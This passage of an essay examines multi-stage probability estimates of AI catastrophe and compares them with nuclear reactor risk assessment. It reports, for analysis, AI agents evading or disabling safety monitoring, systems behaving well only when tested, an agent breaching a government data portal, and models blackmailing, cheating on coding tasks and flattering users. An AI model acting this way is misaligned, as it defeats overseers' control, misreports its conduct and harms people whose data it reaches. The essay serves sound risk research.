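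Most stages in an AI estimate offer no such practice. Powerful AI arrives once, and a trillion-dollar disaster that AI systems cause on their own would be the first of its kind. Some smaller parts do repeat. For example, a developer can plant harmful actions in an AI system's work and count how many a monitor catches. But if an estimate multiplies the probabilities that the monitor fails, that the company misses the problem and that governments lose control, only the first can be based on a count.

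A reactor is also a defined system. WASH-1400 could not prove that it had found every path to an accident, but it could list every large source of radioactivity in a plant. A large release required melted fuel, and engineers understood the physics of melting it, so a core melt is a necessary stage. Even so, fire did not stand out as an important cause in the analysis. An AI catastrophe involves companies, governments and machines that nobody has built yet, so no drawing of the system exists to check for missing parts. Carlsmith's claim that an AI must be able to plan before it will seek power is perhaps the nearest thing to the requirement for melted fuel.

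Regulators have long records of near misses as well. For a 1982 report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The commission examined 529 in detail, classed 169 as possible first steps toward a severe accident, and judged 52 significant. It assigned each of the 52 a probability of ending in core damage. Three Mile Island had the highest, at 100%, followed by the Browns Ferry fire.

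AI developers can also collect reports of misbehaving systems, but scoring them this way is harder. The commission could check which safety systems still worked after each event and look up how often those systems fail. To score an AI incident, an analyst would have to know how likely a small loss of control is to become permanent. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about that probability, so two analysts could read the same incident reports and still disagree as much as before.

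AI risk estimates get outside review, as Carlsmith's did from his reviewers and the superforecasters. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also appointed a committee of national and international experts to review the successor to WASH-1400. Nuclear reviewers can redo a calculation and compare it with a test, as Lewis and colleagues did for the shutdown system. Carlsmith's reviewers could check his reasoning and offer their own credences, but they had no failure records to show which credences were better.

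### A hazard that adapts

Installing a second pump does not make the first more likely to fail, but an AI system with goals of its own might look for a way around each new safeguard. Carlsmith made a similar point by contrasting misaligned AI with a nuclear meltdown.

Suppose one monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful plans and a second misses 1 in 100 of those that get past the first. If the plans are a random sample, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But an AI that can test 10,000 different plans on copies of the monitors has a 63% chance of finding one that gets past both. The error rates and their product are correct for a random plan, but the AI would carry out only a plan that had passed its tests.

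A valve's test record applies to ordinary use because the valve behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. If a system could recognize a test and behave well until it was over, it would produce an excellent record, but engineers would learn little from it about the danger. Engineers who plan for sabotage face some of these problems, and they cannot look up how likely a saboteur is to act as they can look up a valve's failure rate.

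People also adapt. The crew at Browns Ferry found a source of water that the plans did not include, and Lewis and colleagues thought this ability to improvise was probably impossible to quantify. Carlsmith hopes for similar adaptation on a much larger scale, with society responding to an early AI disaster. An AI risk estimate has to allow for improvisation by both people and AI systems, so the lack of good data could make it too high or too low.

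### Expert judgment in engineering

A defender of AI estimates can fairly reply that engineers guess too. WASH-1400 needed subjective probabilities to reach any conclusions about failure rates. Its data on human error were weak, and it borrowed many figures from outside the nuclear industry. Lewis and colleagues did not object, and compared expert judgment to betting odds in horse racing, which match race results remarkably well over time.

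Their approval depended on experience, though. The experts gave probabilities for individual steps of a kind they knew, not for a core melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues worried about major errors only where there was no experience at all, as with the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. They wanted analysts to label such cases and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution. By that standard, most of Carlsmith's premises would need the same label, because they concern events with which nobody has experience.

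A familiar formula can also hide a lack of knowledge. WASH-1400 used a standard curve for random failures to calculate a 63% chance that the last four relief valves at Browns Ferry could have failed earlier than they did. The valves actually failed because they ran on compressed air and had used up their supply. Lewis and colleagues said the same formula would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. The engineers could find this mistake because they could learn how the valves worked. Someone who estimates a 40% chance that society will fail to contain an AI disaster has no such mechanism to inspect, so they can't check the estimate the same way.

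The comparison with engineering leaves room for staged estimates of AI risk but does not justify a precise total. Where data are inadequate, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to work out how accidents could unfold and giving bounds where possible, without pressure to quantify the rest. Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% is closer to that advice than his central estimate of 5%, although both come from judgment.

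### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Researchers have begun to adapt the engineers' methods for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a procedure in which assessors look for hazards by sampling different aspects of an AI system. The assessors then trace causes forward to possible harms and harms back to possible causes, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees. They make their estimates in a workbook, where they must also record their reasoning and uncertainty. A common complaint about WASH-1400 was that outsiders could not follow its calculations, and this record should make it easier for a reviewer to find a bad assumption. But a workbook cannot supply missing failure rates, so the quality of the result still depends on what the assessors know.

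The nonprofit SaferAI has built models of a narrower risk, using more data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI increases the harm from cyberattacks. It first models each attack scenario without AI, dividing the attack into steps with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It then estimates how the factors in the model change as AI systems score higher on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. Human experts and language models both supply these estimates, and the paper compares the two sets.

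The model links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that affect it. The results of repeated random sampling from the network include the proportional increase in expected harm, how much of the increase comes from each factor, and which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general approach and acknowledges advice from specialists in engineering risk, including Vicki Bier.

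Cyberattacks suit this treatment because they happen constantly, so analysts can compare the baseline with real attacks. Anyone can also rerun the skill tests on a new AI system. The weakest step is inferring success against a real target from a test score, which still depends on expert judgment, but later attacks should reveal errors in that judgment.

Another advantage is that the main result is a proportional increase. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 30%, so that 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the middle rate from 20% to 40% and leaves the others unchanged, 6% succeed. The share of successful attempts doubles whatever the other two rates are, so even large errors in those rates don't affect the estimated proportional increase.

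A staged model of AI takeover could give the same kind of result. If a new policy halved the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster leads to permanent disempowerment, and changed nothing else, it would halve Carlsmith's product whether that product was 1% or 40%. This is close to how engineers used WASH-1400 to decide which valve to fix. It does not require knowing the total risk, but it does require finding out whether the policy halves that chance, and there is no baseline of past AI disasters for comparison.

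## Which stages must be testable

People who estimate AI risk have no equivalent of engineers' failure records, so the stages of an AI estimate need some other connection to evidence. Not every stage needs a test. If everyone agrees that a stage is about 95% likely, a test would change little. But when informed people's estimates for a stage range from 1% to 95%, the total depends on whom a reader believes, and only evidence about that stage can make it more reliable.

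### What makes a stage testable

A stage is testable if it meets two conditions. First, it must be worded precisely enough that people who disagree about it can agree in advance on what evidence would count for or against it. Second, that evidence must be available before the decision the estimate is meant to inform. "AI will turn out to be dangerous" fails the first condition. "No war will delay AI before 2043" is precise, but it fails the second condition for a decision made in 2026 because the evidence would come too late.

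Precise questions are hard to write, and even one with a number and a date can leave forecasters unsure what a "yes" would tell them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters whether at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals" by 2030. These are aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any goal. One forecaster thought such examples would be easy to produce and would hardly change their mind. Another complained that everything depended on who judged the examples, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless".

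A stage can be testable without having a reference class. Rosenberg's group also asked whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. There were no past cases to count, but it was clear what would settle the question. Conversely, some forecasters use animal extinctions as a reference class for human extinction, but counting more of them would not test any claim about AI.

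The final outcome does not have to be testable either, and no forecast of extinction is. Nobody will score the forecasts if humanity dies out, and survival to 2070 would barely distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 5%, since it is only about 1.05 times as likely under the lower forecast. Forecasts of large asteroid strikes are hard to test for the same reason, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains that people can still estimate that risk because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones.

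### The stage with the widest uncertainty

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If an author's errors about the stages are independent, their variances also add up:

variance(log product) = variance(log p1) + variance(log p2) + … + variance(log pn).

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so large errors count disproportionately. On a logarithmic scale, distance measures proportional error, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same at 10% as at 40%.

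Suppose an author's estimates for five stages are each equally likely to be 1.2 times too high or 1.2 times too low, while the estimate for a sixth is equally likely to be five times too high or five times too low. Each of the five then contributes 0.033 to the variance of the product's natural logarithm, and the sixth contributes 2.59, which is 94% of the total. One standard deviation of error in the product is a factor of 5.3. Settling all five of the narrower stages would reduce this only to 5, whereas settling the sixth would reduce it to 1.5. If the errors are correlated, the total variance also includes covariances, and evidence about one stage can improve the estimate for another.

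A good test would help most with Carlsmith's third and fifth premises. His reviewers' estimates differed by a factor of 800 on the third, compared with about 10 on the first, and his own credence in the fifth is eight times the superforecasters' median.

There is also a limit on how far any one premise can raise the total, because its probability can't exceed 1. The table shows what Carlsmith's 5.1% would become if a single premise were certain and the other credences stayed the same.

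| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Total if this premise were certain | How far people can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | Largely settled |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | Largely settled |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 12.8% | Partly, but the wording is loose |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | Through smaller disasters |
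| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | Only in parts, on a small scale |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | Hardly, since it is mostly about values |

### Carlsmith's premises in late 2026

AI now clearly has two of the three properties of an APS system, advanced capability and agentic planning. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. The third property, strategic awareness, is more debatable because Carlsmith defined it loosely. Even so, his 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070 would be hard to defend.

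The second premise has fared just as well. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow systems might do the work instead of planning agents. Companies have since built agents and customers have paid for them. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (November 2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, and its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September, according to Infobae (October 2026), *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*

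If we treat the first two premises as certain and leave the other four unchanged, Carlsmith's total rises from about 5% to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Leaving those four unchanged is a simplification. Carlsmith's figures allow for any arrival date up to 2070, and systems that arrive in the 2020s have over forty years to cause a disaster before that deadline. This should raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises somewhat, while each year of wide use without great damage should lower them.

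The third premise is much less settled. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for it shows only that power would help an AI reach many goals. It does not follow that the AI will pursue power, let alone so much that it permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him too, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Almost any AI will have slightly wrong goals, but the argument requires one that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that wants something else enough to outweigh that concern.

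He tested an old example on the language model GPT-4o, asking whether it would infect everyone with tumors to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such models understand what people want, but weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act, since developers train models to give answers like these. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

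There is also evidence of real misbehavior. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents by mid-October. But a list of incidents does not measure how much harder safe systems are to build than unsafe ones. Developers could test the premise better by agreeing on an acceptable rate of serious misbehavior and reporting how much extra time and money they need to reach it.

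For the fourth premise, people can watch for disasters that cost well under a trillion dollars. The known incidents are far smaller. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the prime minister later called the direct effects minor, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

The same incident is slightly relevant to the fifth premise, that people could not regain control. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, but it then began planning tougher rules. Companies can test their own controls more directly. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a three-week exercise in which two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI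 was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, though it has since extended its monitoring to them. A company can repeat this kind of test and count the failures, but no exercise can reproduce a world recovering from a trillion-dollar attack by AI systems.

The sixth premise is mostly ethical. Thorstad mentions philosophers who think that successors to humanity might be wiser than we are, or that preventing future lives is not a loss. No experiment could settle these questions, but an author can state the value judgment and let readers replace it with their own.

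### A forecast with a deadline

The ten-step forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concerns a nearer event, the arrival of what they call transformative AGI by 2043. They defined "human cost or less" as at most $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training costs. AI that cost more would not count, however brilliant. They set the limit above what about 90% of workers earn so that the forecast would not depend on small differences in price.

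| Stage by 2043 | Probability given the earlier stages | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Much closer, but unfinished |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | Some progress, hard to measure |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Probably met for some computer work |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Early factory trials |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | Growing fast |
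| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | Open until 2043 |

The first five stages multiply to about 1.1% and the other five to about 38%, which gives the total of 0.4%.

The 2023 forecast based its doubts about algorithms partly on tasks that AI still could not master, including walking and driving. General-purpose language models can now control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a real humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was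 a proof of concept, so it is not yet evidence of cheap robots in large numbers.

The cost stage has the lowest probability and by far the widest uncertainty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as a guide and estimated that it performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second. They were 80% confident that transformative AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times that amount. They also judged computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years.

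The uncertainty about computing needs carries over to the chip stage. They thought that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion (Xinhua, November 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*), but nobody can say how close that growth brings us to meeting an unknown requirement.

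Even so, 0.4% now looks much too low. If a reader raises the first five stages to 90%, 80%, 60%, 70% and 70% and leaves the other five unchanged, the product rises to about 8%, twenty times the original. The reader can see which changes produced the increase and argue about them one at a time.

The last five stages are harder to check because each requires that something not happen. For example, a war could disprove the forecast's assumption of peace tomorrow, but we can't confirm that assumption until 2043.

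Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy by saying that their stages assume no particular algorithm or timetable. Their only strong technical assumption is that transformative AGI will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors. They also adjusted the later probabilities for a world on course for AGI, where they expected more regulation and more danger from engineered pandemics, but less from natural ones. They used the same framework to argue that transformative AGI is fairly likely by 2100, so it does not make every forecast low.

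One critic pointed out that much of the forecast's war risk came from a possible invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, although the previous stage assumed a huge expansion of chip production. One author called this a great criticism and accepted that the war risk might be too high. The critic also asked why the forecast included events that could derail AI but not events that could put it back on track, such as an international race. Giving each of three such events a 5% chance of success raised the total to about 14%, and giving each 1% raised it to about 3%. The author agreed that including them was reasonable. The 14% is probably too high, since a world decades behind schedule would need an enormous push, but the omission could easily matter more than several of the listed stages.

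Another critic could not tell what the first stage's 60% referred to, because later stages covered learning speed and cost. The author explained that it meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. This definition overlaps with the second stage and possibly the third, so the forecast may count the same doubt more than once. The forecast has a clear deadline, but its first stage was not defined precisely enough to test.

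### Looking for evidence that would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for short-term evidence about existential risk that opponents would both accept. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical of high risk estimates, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were more concerned, all experts in the subject. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

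Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs by video every two weeks. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They and the researchers suggested about 250 indicators. The researchers turned the most promising into questions, asking how likely each event was by 2030 and, if it happened, how likely an existential catastrophe would be by 2100. Participants gave most questions about ten minutes' thought and gave four about an hour. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years, so a peaceful loss of control to AI would not count.

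The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI rather than anything the skeptics had said. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, because each side could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

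One of the best indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 25%. Such a finding would have raised the skeptics' risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. METR's work on OpenAI's monitoring does not settle the question, because human researchers, not an AI acting alone, found the weaknesses.

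AI has since settled another of the indicators, which was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and the concerned group 10%. The Navier–Stokes solution is enough for a "yes", although the rules leave the formal decision to a panel. But a precise question with a clear answer can still be nearly useless for settling a dispute about risk, and neither group had expected this answer to matter much. With a "yes", the skeptics' median risk estimate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% instead of about 24%.

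The skeptics' forecast was twice as good in this case, but one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. A larger comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and subject experts from an earlier tournament performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

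Most of the disagreement was about things nobody will know by 2030. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years.

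The two sides also disagreed about staged reasoning itself, with the skeptics giving less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that this follows from the sides' positions, because a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while a concerned person has to explain why the future will be different. Another reader agreed but thought this did not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a fair reason for caution, but the first argument on the skeptics' own list, that many things would have to go wrong, also has many steps.

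### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. They do not object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it must give more justification than a high number chosen by a forecaster.

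They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, but none are similar enough to AI extinction. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as Sherlock Holmes does when a jewel is hidden in one of six busts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The third is personal judgment, but experts' judgments differ enormously. In the earlier tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero.

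They argue that we cannot use a good record on other questions to decide whom to trust, because errors about rare events barely affect ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record.

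This argument is strong against a single figure for extinction but weaker against the stages, because their probabilities are mostly not tiny. Suppose the chance that a major AI disaster becomes permanent is either 5% or 40%. If ten such disasters occurred and people recovered from all of them, that result would be about 100 times as likely at 5% as at 40%, so ten cases would be enough to distinguish the two estimates. Carlsmith's fifth premise can't yet be tested this way because no such disasters have occurred.

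Defenders of forecasting reply that published probabilities make people accountable for their views, which vague warnings do not. One reader of the essay also objected that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. This is right, but it doesn't justify any particular estimate. A government can look for policies that make sense across a wide range of risks.

Another response is to report ignorance separately from chance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one face has a star and that three others might. Your "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one face certainly has one, and its "plausibility" is 4/6, because up to four faces could. Looking at the three unknown faces would make you less ignorant, while more rolls might not. For a stage that nobody has tested, reporting both figures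 may be more honest than reporting one. An official would still have to decide how cautious to be within the range.

### Theories that fit any evidence

A stage can also be untestable because its supporters can explain any result. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* about Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book predicts that AI trained by present methods will develop alien goals. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer. They ask what the theory predicts about existing AI systems and do not demand an example of a murderous superintelligence.

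Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples of AI models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, not alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that good behavior is poor evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

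The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody selected the coworker from thousands of candidates for seeming generous. Suppose a safe AI behaves well in 99% of tests and an unsafe one, trained to please, behaves well in 90%. After one good result, someone who started at even odds should be only 52% confident that the AI is safe. The result is weak evidence of safety, and the theory's supporters should say what kind of good behavior would be stronger evidence. One reader added that the most dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are much more capable, and that people dismiss early demonstrations as artificial. Another pointed out that an AI with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous enough.

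Recent incidents show why opponents should agree on a test beforehand. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. People who expect alien goals and people who expect fixable mistakes can both count this as support for their view.

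The deeper dispute is whether people can learn about stronger systems by testing weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a sharp gap between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI strong enough to do so, and that safety methods must work the first time AI crosses it. Barnett and colleagues expect many systems in between, comparable to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They point out that developers made language models far more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. Almost nothing people learn in time will bear on Carlsmith's fifth premise if the gap is sharp, but they will have many chances to learn if progress is gradual.

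Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before superhuman AI arrives. The third question has become easier to check. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Sable's developer does no real safety testing, which Kraus found implausible for a system so advanced. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then, according to Anthropic's post *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company had given six METR staff employee-like access. At least one of the story's assumptions about how people would behave, that a developer would skip real safety testing at this stage, has therefore turned out wrong, though the story was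 an illustration rather than a forecast and testing does not guarantee safety.

### What an untestable stage leaves

The testable stages of a model limit the total probability even when another stage is untestable. If good evidence showed that Carlsmith's third premise had only a 1% chance of being true, the probability of catastrophe through all six stages could not exceed 1%, whatever anyone thought about the fifth. Evidence that confirms a stage weakens that stage's limit on the total. The first two premises are now nearly certain, so the total depends even more on opinions about the other four.

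Sometimes an official can also avoid choosing a number for the untestable stage. If the first two premises are certain and the third, fourth and sixth have Carlsmith's probabilities, the total risk is about 0.25 times the probability of permanent disempowerment. An official who would act on a 1% risk then only needs to believe that this probability is above 4%, and the superforecasters' 5% is just enough. An official who would act only on a 5% risk needs a probability above 20%, so the decision depends on whether to believe Carlsmith or the superforecasters. The first official's decision could also depend on that choice. If the fourth premise had a probability of 25% instead of 65%, the threshold for a 1% risk would rise from 4% to nearly 11%, above the superforecasters' 5%.

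When the decision depends on the untestable stage, the final probability is a record of its author's opinion. It can still show what Carlsmith believes, or where two people disagree. But multiplying his 40% for that stage by five better-supported numbers gives a reader who doubts the 40% no new reason to accept it.

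## Telling an estimate from a rhetorical device

A number that only records its author's opinion can still be useful if the author formed that opinion by thinking about AI. Critics of staged estimates often suspect that the format produced the number instead, and that the author would have reached much the same figure with different evidence. A rhetorical device, in this sense, is a format that moves an audience's probability in one direction regardless of the evidence.

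This definition concerns an argument's effect, not its author's intent. A sincere author can mislead readers, and may have been misled by the format first. An author can also set out to persuade and still be right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders openly wanted the contest judges to lower their probabilities, and if the paper's ten conditional probabilities had been correct, the judges should have done so.

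Every way of asking a question influences the answer to some degree. A good estimate changes when the evidence changes and stays about the same when only the layout of the question changes, while the reverse is true of a rhetorical device.

### Checks a reader can make

One check is to apply the format to past events whose outcomes are known, listing stages or objections in the same style and using only what people knew beforehand. Making one famous success look improbable proves little, because some successes were improbable. The format is suspect if it gives about the same low probability to events that happened as to events that didn't.

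Readers can also test an estimate by merging or splitting stages. If an author gave two neighboring stages 30% each, someone who hasn't seen those numbers should put the chance of both at about 9%. Readers can also compare the total with Soares's 1 in 2ⁿ, the result of giving each of n stages even odds. A total close to that may be correct, but the author should be able to say what evidence led to it.

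An author should also give omitted routes a probability, even a rough one, and break the opposite outcome into stages too.

The final test is whether the author would have accepted a different result. Readers can't observe this directly, but there are often signs. Kaufman chose the probability at which he would sign up for cryonics before he built his model. Other authors publish a total that surprises them, or correct a number when a reader finds a mistake. If an author adjusts the stage probabilities until their product matches a figure he already believed, the calculation provides no further evidence for that figure.

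### Hanania's ten objections

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Richard Hanania tried to explain why he had always found the arguments for AI catastrophe somewhat compelling but felt they were wrong. He argued that skeptics need only one good objection. If there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

He then listed eight real objections, with probabilities that he said he had just made up. They included a 30% chance that alignment is easy, a 35% chance that AI research stagnates indefinitely, and a 10% chance that AI systems keep one another in check. The chance that all eight are false is about 12%. He reduced this to 4% by allowing for the chance that nobody can prevent the catastrophe, or that politics gets in the way. The 4% is therefore the chance of a catastrophe that people could have prevented, and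 a reader who remembers it as the total risk will understate that risk by a factor of three.

The 89% figure comes from treating the ten objections as independent. Depending on how they overlap, the same ten numbers could give a combined probability anywhere from 20% to 100%.

Hanania noticed some overlap in his own list. He thought the objection that AI will seek power only if someone programs it to was a special case of alignment being easy. Two objections about the nature of intelligence were also similar. If we count each pair once, at the higher of its two probabilities, the chance that all the objections are false rises from 12% to 22%. Hanania thought there were more ways to split objections than to combine them, and that listing every way of solving alignment would make the pessimists' case look worse. But a longer list doesn't make anyone more likely to solve alignment, so the effect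 he describes is a reason to distrust the format.

Each objection also has to be enough to prevent catastrophe by itself. Permanent stagnation in AI research probably would be. But Hanania wrote that AI systems checking one another could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities, and if power-seeking has to be programmed in, somebody might do it. Suppose each of the ten objections, if true, prevents catastrophe only half the time. Each then has a 10% chance of preventing it instead of 20%. The chance that at least one does so falls from 89% to 65%, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 11% to 35%.

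The format also does badly on past events. In January 2020, a skeptic could have found ten reasons why no Covid vaccine would be in use within a year. For instance, no company had brought an mRNA vaccine to market, and trials usually took years. At 20% each, the ten reasons give an 89% chance of failure, but people were receiving the vaccine that December. A skeptic in 1984 could have found ten reasons to doubt there would be an HIV vaccine by 1990, reached the same 89%, and been right. A careful skeptic would have given the two lists different probabilities, but then any accuracy would have come from the evidence for each reason, and Hanania offers very little evidence for his.

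One of Hanania's readers pointed out that the argument also works in reverse. There are many ways AI could kill everyone, and only one has to succeed. Ten ways with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of doom. A LessWrong post, *The statement IABIED is true even if the book IABIED is...*, makes a similar argument, that the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) holds even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments are wrong. Hanania puts the burden of proof on whoever tells an elaborate story, while the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues put it on people who doubt the risk.

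He gives no probability to catastrophes that happen even though one of his objections is true. The only omissions he mentions are further objections, which would lower the risk. He admits that his doubts could be motivated reasoning, because he would hate to give up his other subjects for a narrow technical issue. But the essay doesn't explain why each of the ten objections should get 20% instead of 5%. At 5% each, the pessimists would be only 40% likely to be wrong.

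The ten-objection calculation is a rhetorical device because it contains no evidence about AI. Hanania is right that several weak objections can add up to a strong case, but this depends on which objections they are. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, the debate host Liron Shapira later tried to find out exactly where Hanania rejects the argument, which is more useful to know than how many objections he can list.

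### The 2.76% post

Shapira's list of eleven ways to reject the argument for doom underlies both the 17.42% estimate and a lower one. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gave a probability to each claim he thought relevant. He put 15% on artificial general intelligence not arriving by 2040, 30% on intelligence bringing moral goodness, 20% on people stopping a misaligned AI in time, and 50% on AI not trying to conquer the universe. He also put 20% on people being able to align a superintelligent AI if they try, and 80% on peace following if they succeed. Three other claims got 1% each.

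Robins used a flowchart, and his result was 30.63%. Multiplying the chances that all nine claims are false gives 3.7%, but that would be a mistake because the 80% chance of peace applies only if somebody has aligned the AI.

Robins got the low number in the title by multiplying 30.63% by three "Bayes factors", so the stages did not produce it. A Bayes factor measures how much more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. He chose 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters saw little risk, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. Together these factors cut the estimate by a factor of eleven.

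A commenter pointed out that with these factors, the answer could never be higher than 9%, whatever Robins thought about the eleven claims. This limit arises because Robins multiplied the probability by the Bayes factors, when he should have multiplied the odds. His 30.63% corresponds to odds of about 0.44, and multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.04, or a probability of 3.8%. The error made little difference to him, but it would matter a great deal to someone who accepted almost the whole argument. If the stages gave 99%, the correct calculation would leave the risk at 90%, while Robins's would reduce it to 9%. A method that caps every reader's estimate at 9%, whatever they know about AI, meets the definition of a rhetorical device, even though Robins plainly didn't intend one.

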